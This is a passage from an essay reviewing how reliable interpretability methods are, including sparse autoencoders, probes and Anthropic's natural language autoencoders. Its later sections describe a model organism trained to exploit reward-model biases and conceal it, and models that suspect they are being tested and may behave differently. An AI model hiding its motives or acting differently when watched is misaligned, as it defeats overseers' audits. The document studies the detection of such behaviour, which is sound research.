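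Neither term of the loss depends on what the features mean. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with "French" along (1, 0), "cooking" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "law" along (−0.5, −0.87). A French recipe then produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). The correct breakdown uses "French" and "cooking" with a coefficient of 1 each, so its penalty is 2λ. But a dictionary with a separate entry for French recipes, (0.5, 0.87), reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only λ, so the wrong breakdown has the lower loss.

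### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random parameters. As a control, they also used the trained model but gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, which left no consistent pattern to find.

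They then scored the dictionaries with the usual method, in which a language model reads passages where an entry is active and writes a description of the entry. It is then given passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomized one. This agrees with a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

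Descriptions that score well on random models can be correct. A random network still gives the same word similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find an entry that responds to the word "river", and "the word river" is then a correct description. But the score doesn't show that the entry reveals something the network learned. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each entry, they found a difference between trained and randomized models that the usual score had not detected. In the trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the randomized models they still responded to only one word or a few.

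By 2026 researchers had other ways to tell trained from random models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and checks which dictionary entries reappear. Descriptions of entries from a random GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could score well, but the entries did not reappear. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how uneven a dictionary's geometry is. The unevenness was higher for a small trained model than for its random copy in all ten layers compared. This result is encouraging but comes from a single pair of models.

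An explanation method can also pass the random-model test outright. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw numbers of an activation, without training anything. The same search found no coherent features in random versions of three language models. The closest result came from the random version of Mistral 7B, where one supposed feature grouped "widely", "itched" and "installed".

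Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the explainer instead. They trained autoencoders on ordinary trained models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, but fixed either the dictionary entries or the encoder's weights at random values. In a milder version, training could change the entries, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned the right features, fully trained autoencoders should score clearly higher than these partly random ones.

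It barely beat the milder version, with its descriptions scoring 0.90 against 0.88. But the milder version could still learn a good deal, because an entry with a similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to it. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse on some measures. *Explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, was 0.85 with full training and about 0.6 with either part fixed.

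When the researchers picked the single entry that best detected a concept such as sentiment, a fixed random dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries, enough that some will match almost any concept by luck.

### A hundred random networks as the yardstick

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal tracked the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many places, some of which were bound to match by chance, and had deliberately made no correction for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of networks need the same kind of caution, and turns the randomized-model test into a proper significance test. A researcher scores the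 explainer on the trained network and then on *B* randomized copies. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If 4 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, *p* is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty copies can be enough to get *p* below 0.05, since *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them does as well.

The paper tries this on *probes*, small models trained to predict some property from activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones well above chance at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

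In a third experiment, a probe predicted about 45 per cent of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the numbers that Pythia-160m assigns to their names before any layer has processed them. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. By the last layers, the probe did much better with the trained model than with the random ones, so this time the trained layers had contributed to the result.

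The experiment shows that guessing is too weak a baseline for a claim about what a network computes, because a probe can beat guessing with information that was already in the input. Words like "terrible" and "wonderful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment, and random layers preserve much of that information. The result does not imply that BERT ignores sentiment.

### Systems whose workings are known

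Beating a random network shows that an explainer has found something the network learned, but the explainer may still describe it wrongly. To check the description, researchers need a system with a known mechanism. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early Atari and Apple machines and whose every part engineers understand. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

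"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Removing some of them stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games tested. Those transistors help with small operations, such as adding two numbers, that Donkey Kong happens to need and the other games don't. A neuroscientist with the same correct measurements might have wrongly concluded that the transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong. Switching off parts of a neural network could mislead researchers in the same way. The methods might work better on trained networks, which are quite unlike a chip that people designed, but somebody would have to show that they do.

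Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and produced activations by adding together about 20 of them at a time. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries, and counted how many of the true directions each one found.

When all the directions were equally common, one kind of autoencoder, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. The other three kinds found almost none. BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, recovered only 3 out of 3,200. Yet all three reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which looks respectable. In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four kinds reached 0.71, but TopK found 43 per cent of the directions, while the others found only 7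 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. A user who saw only the explained variance could not have known that TopK was better.

Autoencoders did better in a smaller experiment on artificial data by Heap and colleagues, where they recovered the true features almost perfectly as long as they had enough entries and the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests of this sort typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs used 32 times as many, which is closer to how people use autoencoders on real models. But on a real model, nobody knows in advance whether the conditions for success hold.

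Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a language model by training it to have an odd habit, then test whether an explanation method can find the habit without being told what it is. They call such a model a *model organism*. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how well interpretability tools do on these models depends strongly on how the researchers trained in the habit. A tool that finds planted habits 80 per cent of the time may therefore do much better or worse on habits that a model picked up in ordinary training.

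Scoring these tests is also difficult. *The Model Organism Lottery* looks at up to 150 of the most active autoencoder entries for each model and measures what fraction a judge links to the planted habit. But a judge looking for a particular habit will see signs of it in unrelated entries. To find out how often this happens, the study has the judge for one habit look at models with a different one. This gives only seven control scores for each threshold, which is too few. Some thresholds were higher than every control score, and others were lower than several.

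### New inputs and interventions

Networks in practical use have no planted answer, but researchers can still test an explanation by using it to make predictions. In 2023 OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers scored the predictions against the real values. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

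Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron with such an explanation responds to *all and only* the texts that fit its description, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes what the model does with the concept. Even the highest-scoring explanations made many errors on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

An explanation can score well and still do badly on such a test if the scoring includes few near misses. Suppose an autoencoder entry responds only to tennis, but its description is "sport". A common scoring method, which Korznikov and colleagues also use, takes 50 passages that activate the entry and 50 random ones that don't. The first 50 are all about tennis, so they fit the description. If two of the random passages are about football, a judge who follows the description gets 98 out of 100 right. If all 50 of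 the random passages were replaced with passages about football, the judge would get every one of those wrong.

Researchers now mostly describe autoencoder entries, because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. To save compute, Paulo and colleagues replaced OpenAI's predictions in 2024 with yes-or-no questions about which words or passages activate an entry. In the same year, Choi and colleagues trained a small model on the best descriptions so that it could produce more of them with less compute. Most recently, researchers have trained language models to put a whole activation into words. None of these methods supplies the missing near misses, and random networks can also get the scores that the yes-or-no questions produce.

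Tests by intervention have improved more. One of them, RAVEL, replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 on it in most settings, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for those with a fixed random dictionary. The gap is real, but the random score is high for entries that mean nothing, probably because the test includes a training step that chooses which of tens of thousands of coefficients to replace.

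Explanations can also fail when the kind of text changes. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Kissane and colleagues, who found an autoencoder entry for refusing a request in chat-formatted text, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Someone who tested the explanation only on chats would have had good evidence for too broad a claim.

### Counting the rival explanations

An explanation may pass every test so far while another, incompatible one passes too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used brute force to search for such incompatible explanations of tiny networks they had trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "one without the other, or the other without the one". A full explanation has to identify which way the network uses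 and which neurons carry out each step.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could try removing every possible combination of neurons and connections. They found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fit the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

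They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that carry them out. To test a match, a researcher copies the activations for one step of the algorithm from a run on one input into a run on another, and the output must change exactly as the algorithm predicts every time. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

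As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't reduce the number to one.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two explanations count as rivals even if they assign the same algorithm to different neurons. The networks also had a lot of spare capacity for such an easy task. When Méloux and colleagues trained them on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to four. A language model performs many tasks, so it may have less room for duplicates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone,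 so a modest increase in size doesn't remove the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons why rival explanations survive. An explanation is *underspecified* if the evidence doesn't distinguish it from its rivals. The analyst who explained a bank's decisions by income, when the bank was using postcodes, had this problem because her records mostly fitted both explanations. A behaviour is *overdetermined* if the network actually contains several mechanisms that could each produce it alone. Underspecification mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and a researcher can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, and requires more varied interventions.

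The paper's example of overdetermination is a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. Switching off A doesn't change the output, so a researcher might conclude that A plays no part. But if she sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which it couldn't if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both neurons.

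Two interventions are enough to answer the question here because it is obvious which ones to try, which is usually not the case in a large network. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect", following McGrath and colleagues. It could be why switching off the sentiment neuron that Leavitt and Morcos describe made so little difference.

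It doesn't matter if an explanation has rivals, as long as they all agree on every question that anyone will ask. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that predicting well is all an explanation has to do, and note that physicists use two formulations of mechanics that posit different things and predict the same results. Rivals do matter in the example with A and B, because the explanations disagree about what happens when someone changes A, and anyone repairing the network needs to know that. If the evidence can't decide between them, a researcher can still truthfully report that either neuron would be enough.

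### Four families of method, three standards

In May 2026 Lee and colleagues rated four families of method against three scientific standards. A claim is *falsifiable* if some test could prove it wrong, *reproducible* if other runs and slightly different conditions give the same result, and *predictive* if it correctly forecasts what will happen in new situations. The four families were sparse autoencoders, probes, attention displays and concept bottleneck models. Attention displays show how much weight a language model gives to each earlier word. Concept bottleneck models are built to predict concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and to base their final output on those concepts.

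| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention displays | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. However, the ratings are the judgement of people who know the field, and they give no scoring procedure, so another group might fill in the table differently. The "no" for the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders seems too harsh, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that some dictionary entries reappear across training runs. The "yes" for probes also means less than it appears to, because a probe can find sentiment in a hundred random networks as reliably as in a trained one.

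### How much this counts against reliability

These tests strongly support one premise of the argument from research practice, that an explainer can do well by its field's standards without being right. The usual score for autoencoder descriptions was about as high on large random models as on trained ones. Explained variance was the same for an autoencoder that found 43 per cent of the true features as for one that found 7 per cent. Choosing explainers by these scores alone would let through a large share of the bad ones.

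But the tests give much less support to the idea that explanation methods fail because they share a technique with the systems they explain. Guided backpropagation is a fixed formula, and Jonas and Kording's transistor removal involved no training either, yet both were misleading. Méloux and colleagues found their rival circuits by trying every combination. By contrast, a trained TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of the artificial features in one experiment. In each of the failures, a wrong explanation could easily meet the standard used to judge it.

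Nearly all of these tests, like the earlier criticism of saliency maps, came from machine learning researchers themselves, which shows that the field's practice can produce unfavorable results about its own methods. The tests are also largely independent of the explainers whose flaws they reveal, since a researcher who has just filled a network with random numbers knows without an explainer that it has learned nothing.

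The correction was slow, however. Adebayo and colleagues published their test in 2018, and sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023. Bricken and colleagues compared a trained model with a random one that year, but the models had only one layer, and the reassuring result didn't hold for larger models. Heap and colleagues didn't publish their test until 2025, and in the meantime many people drew stronger conclusions from the scores than the scores supported.

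It is still hard to say whether newer methods fail less often than older ones, because no study discussed here runs the same tests on the explainers of 2018 and those of 2026. The published failures are also not a random sample, since a surprising failure makes a better paper than a method that works about as well as expected. These failures are good reason to distrust an explanation supported only by one of the usual scores, but they don't establish a failure rate for explanations that have also outperformed those from random networks, found planted mechanisms and predicted the results of interventions. Researchers have put very few explanations through all of these tests.

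## A worked case: language models trained to describe their own activations

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes an explainer that writes plain English. They trained a language model to take in one activation and write a few short passages about it, and they call the system a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA has much in common with its target model. It is built with the same technique, it consists of modified copies of the target, and its designers followed the same research practice, choosing some settings by trying several and keeping the ones that scored best. If sharing these things makes an explainer unreliable, that unreliability should be visible in NLAs.

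### From activation to English and back

An NLA has two parts. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation into the prompt by replacing the numbers that normally represent a placeholder. The verbalizer writes an explanation, usually four or five snippets. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target model's earlier layers, up to the layer that the activation came from. It receives the explanation but not the activation, and outputs a list of numbers that should be as close as possible to the original activation.

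Let *h* be an activation, scaled to length 1, let *z* be the verbalizer's explanation of it, and let *R*(*z*) be the reconstruction. Training lowers the *reconstruction loss*, which is the average over many activations of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The paper reports this loss as the *fraction of variance explained*, which is calculated by dividing the loss by the loss from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

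The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by *reinforcement learning* instead, because the loss has no gradient with respect to a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations with lower loss more likely.

A fresh copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore gave both parts a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the fraction of variance explained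 to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

So the verbalizer first learns to describe activations by training on guesses that another model made from the text, without access to any activations.

### Neither truth nor readability earns a reward

The reconstruction loss depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, so a false or unreadable explanation could still give a low loss. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The warm start prevents this, together with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned there, but neither measure rewards the verbalizer for writing true explanations.

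Even readable text might contain a hidden code. For instance, the reconstructor might use information in the order of the snippets that a person would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Rewriting the explanations to remove contradictions, or cutting them to two or three sentences, lowered it more, but those changes also remove information.

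Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result with an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A model outside the NLA reworded each explanation, and Denamganaï compared how much this shifted the reconstruction with how much it shifted when the explanation was replaced by one from a different conversation. The typical rewording shifted the reconstruction only 2 per cent as much as a replacement did. About one rewording in twenty shifted it more than a quarter as much, and nobody could have identified these by reading them. On the whole, though, the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words.

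### Editing an explanation to change the model

If the words in an explanation correspond to something the target model uses, changing them should make it possible to change what the model does. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, a line that ends with "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanations mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line.

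With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The replacement worked consistently on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

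A second edit avoids the possible objection that pushing "mouse" into any activation makes a model more likely to write "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. Odd answers became more common, and a push in a random direction had less effect.

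Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out a weaker reading. The push carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that some internal state influences the answer, but that state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. This reading is enough to explain the result. The set-up is also fragile, since changing the size of the reward greatly changed the model's answers, and the researchers struggled to reproduce its behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

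Even on the weaker reading, the edits show that at least some words in an explanation match directions in the activation that affect the target model's behaviour. The usual scores for sparse autoencoders don't show this.

### How many of the claims are false

NLAs also *confabulate*, producing fluent statements that nothing in the target model or its input supports. In the rhyme experiment, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To find out how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation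 named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

One critic of the method puts the rate of confabulation at 35 to 75 per cent. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report that the paper found 64 per cent of claims about themes plausible, 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. The remaining 36, 72 and 76 per cent roughly match the critic's range, but the range reflects differences between kinds of claim, and someone who relies only on themes faces the lower figure. These figures cover only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning, which are the main reason to use an NLA.

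Other groups found higher rates of confabulation in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, judged between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. When they trained their own NLAs for three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. In an NLA that Zhang and Turner trained for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. The rate may have stayed flat in the original paper because of the larger Claude models, the training data or the judge.

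Yet the same explanations carry a lot of information. Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the explanation and ten possible continuations of the original text, and it chose the true continuation at least 96 per cent of the time for every released NLA.

### Why training keeps false claims

To test whether training would correct a bad start, Zhang and Turner told Claude to write warm-start summaries in which every statement was false. The NLA that learned from these summaries explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for the normal one, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible.

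This is probably partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last word, it reached 0.67. They also suggest that false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. For example, if every text about medicine led to an invented disease and every text about law to an invented judge, the inventions would help the reconstructor tell the texts apart.

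In a third experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every explanation, but fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed it completely, because a constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Training thus removes text that is useless for reconstruction, but it can keep false text.

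Lek and colleagues found that it can also fail to reward text that is true and informative. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this down to east or west. If the reconstructor guesses east, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has an error of 0, 4, 2 or 2 with equal probability, which also averages 2. No other guess does better in either case, so the verbalizer earns no extra reward for ruling out two of the four directions. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that rewards such information, and report that it limited the growth of confabulation in three models. Their remedy is also a trained system, and they judged it by measured scores.

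### Reconstruction as a check on a single claim

To test individual claims with the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so they regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any one claim.

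Šekrst and Geld explain why it could hardly be a strong one. They imagine a two-part explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second part would leave the reconstruction just as good, and replacing it with a false account of what the state does would matter only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. The loss rewards an explanation for identifying the right activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does.

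Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly by comparing how closely the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from different explanations. The right explanation gave a closer reconstruction than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it gave a closer reconstruction than a version with a single altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60 per cent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance with 35 conversations. An accurate rewording also changed the reconstruction far more than a false word did.

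The 60 per cent figure should be treated with some caution because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original claim was true. Lek and colleagues judged 93 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same Qwen model to be unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case a near-chance result is weak evidence about whether the reconstructor can recognise a true one. The deletion experiment provides better evidence, and it also showed only a weak signal.

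### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The most practical test was an audit of a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had added documents to its training data about a fictitious Oxford study of *reward models*, models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploit flaws in reward models.

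The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use various tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of its attempts, so an NLA is more useful for finding such a motive than for ruling one out.

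The researchers built the NLA from the model organism itself, so the verbalizer's own parameters also contained information about the fictitious study. When an explanation mentioned the study, that information might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's parameters. This may not matter for an audit, since the auditor learns what the model knows either way, but it does matter if the explanation is supposed to show what the model was using at that moment.

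Some evidence suggests that the activation contributed to the mentions of reward models. They appeared most often at the position where the model's reply begins, and earlier research had often found activity related to reward models there. NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models, although they did mention particular biases. If the verbalizer's output came only from its own knowledge, we would expect it to depend less on the layer.

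### Whether the model suspects a test

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that in one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed such signs 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never mentioned a suspicion. The figure was below 1 per cent for real conversations on its website.

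Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use. They increased or decreased when the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of a test, and tended to become rarer when Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts, or to the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way.

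Two details in the paper support the researchers' caution. The method flagged two of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing tests, so the topic alone was apparently enough to trigger it. In a test where Claude sometimes wrote down its suspicion, the explanations showed signs of suspicion less often than Claude's own words did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response, but even explanations from positions right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

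### Ranking the checks by independence

Some of these checks are more likely than others to repeat the NLA's errors. The table lists them from most to least independent, and includes a case in which an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language.

| Check | What decides the result | Overlap with the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty training data | Files that people can read | Almost none |
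| Editing rhymes and rewards | The target model's output | The reconstructor supplies the edit |
| Comparing claims with the input | The input text | A Claude model makes the comparison |
| Auditing a planted motive | A record of what researchers planted | Claude models investigate and grade, and the verbalizer comes from the audited model |
| Making prompts more or less test-like | The difference between the conditions | Claude models rewrite prompts and grade explanations |
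| Agreement with sparse autoencoders | Another trained explainer | It learns from the same kind of activations |
| Reconstruction | The reconstructor | It starts from the same model and trains with the verbalizer |

The order of the middle rows is debatable, but the top and bottom are fairly clear. In the foreign-language case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. These would have existed even if nobody had built an NLA, and the search could have found nothing. A further step would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops.

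Agreement with sparse autoencoders provides much less support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement, but both tools learn to reconstruct the same kind of activations, and both could detect the subject of the text while missing what the model does with it. The earlier calculation showed that agreement adds little when two tools can share errors in this way.

Using Claude models as judges is a milder problem than it seems. Haiku 4.5 had access to the input text and the verbalizer did not, so their mistakes should be rather different. Groups outside Anthropic that used their own judges found even more false claims. People also calibrated some of the graders. Two of the researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 until its grades agreed with theirs. They also graded 186 explanations for signs that the model suspected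 a test, and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent. But this agreement shows only that the grader can tell whether an explanation mentions a test, not whether the explanation is right about the model.

More independent checks tend to cover fewer explanations. Every explanation has a reconstruction score, but the researchers used the training-data search to settle only one question about one odd behaviour, and they chose which such cases to publish. The most independent checks therefore support using an NLA to suggest hypotheses, some of which have turned out to be right and hard to reach otherwise, but they don't provide a success rate for the next explanation. The paper likewise recommends reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means.

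### The target's contents or the verbalizer's guesses

A verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add information that the activation doesn't contain. For example, an activation might encode only the Eiffel Tower, and the verbalizer might add Paris to the explanation. Because the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, either one could have linked the tower to Paris, and the explanation would look the same in both cases.

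The same question arises for *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Their training examples come from conversations in which the right answer is known from an earlier instruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. The researchers give more weight to explanations that nobody prompted. Asking an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, for example, would have suggested an answer.

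Several studies suggest that guessing is common. Denamganaï reports that Li and colleagues could solve the existing benchmarks for such tools using only the conversation, without any activations, and that the tools' answers often reflected their own knowledge rather than the target's. Denamganaï also reports work by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbalizer, though the swap lost roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of a typical explanation is a summary of the text, which would help reconstruct almost any model's activations.

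A fairer test uses something that the target model knows and the explainer doesn't. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had been further trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. An NLA built for the original model doesn't have the secret word stored in its parameters, so it presumably got the word from the activations. Denamganaï reports that Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that activation oracles could recover secrets that a model had learned in training and that never came up in the conversation.

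These tools' descriptions can contain both information from the target model and guesses, in equally confident wording. The secret-word experiments succeed partly because the researchers know which word to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to decide which of an explanation's many claims to believe.

### Complexity or testability

In 2026 a critic urged caution about tools like NLAs because they are as uninterpretable as the models they are supposed to interpret. They can fail in more ways than simple tools, are expensive to retrain when something goes wrong, and can invent things, which a probe that outputs a single number cannot do. The critic recommended using simple methods where they are good enough, and generally trusting methods less the more complex they are. This argument resembles Hankins's dilemma but is milder, since it allows some trust in an opaque explainer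 and accepts that NLAs are good at generating hypotheses.

The critic grants that validation matters most. People trust AlphaFold, a complex system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its predictions have matched experimental results. But the most important questions about a language model, such as whether it is secretly pursuing its own aims, have no known answers to check against. The critic therefore uses complexity as a substitute for validation.

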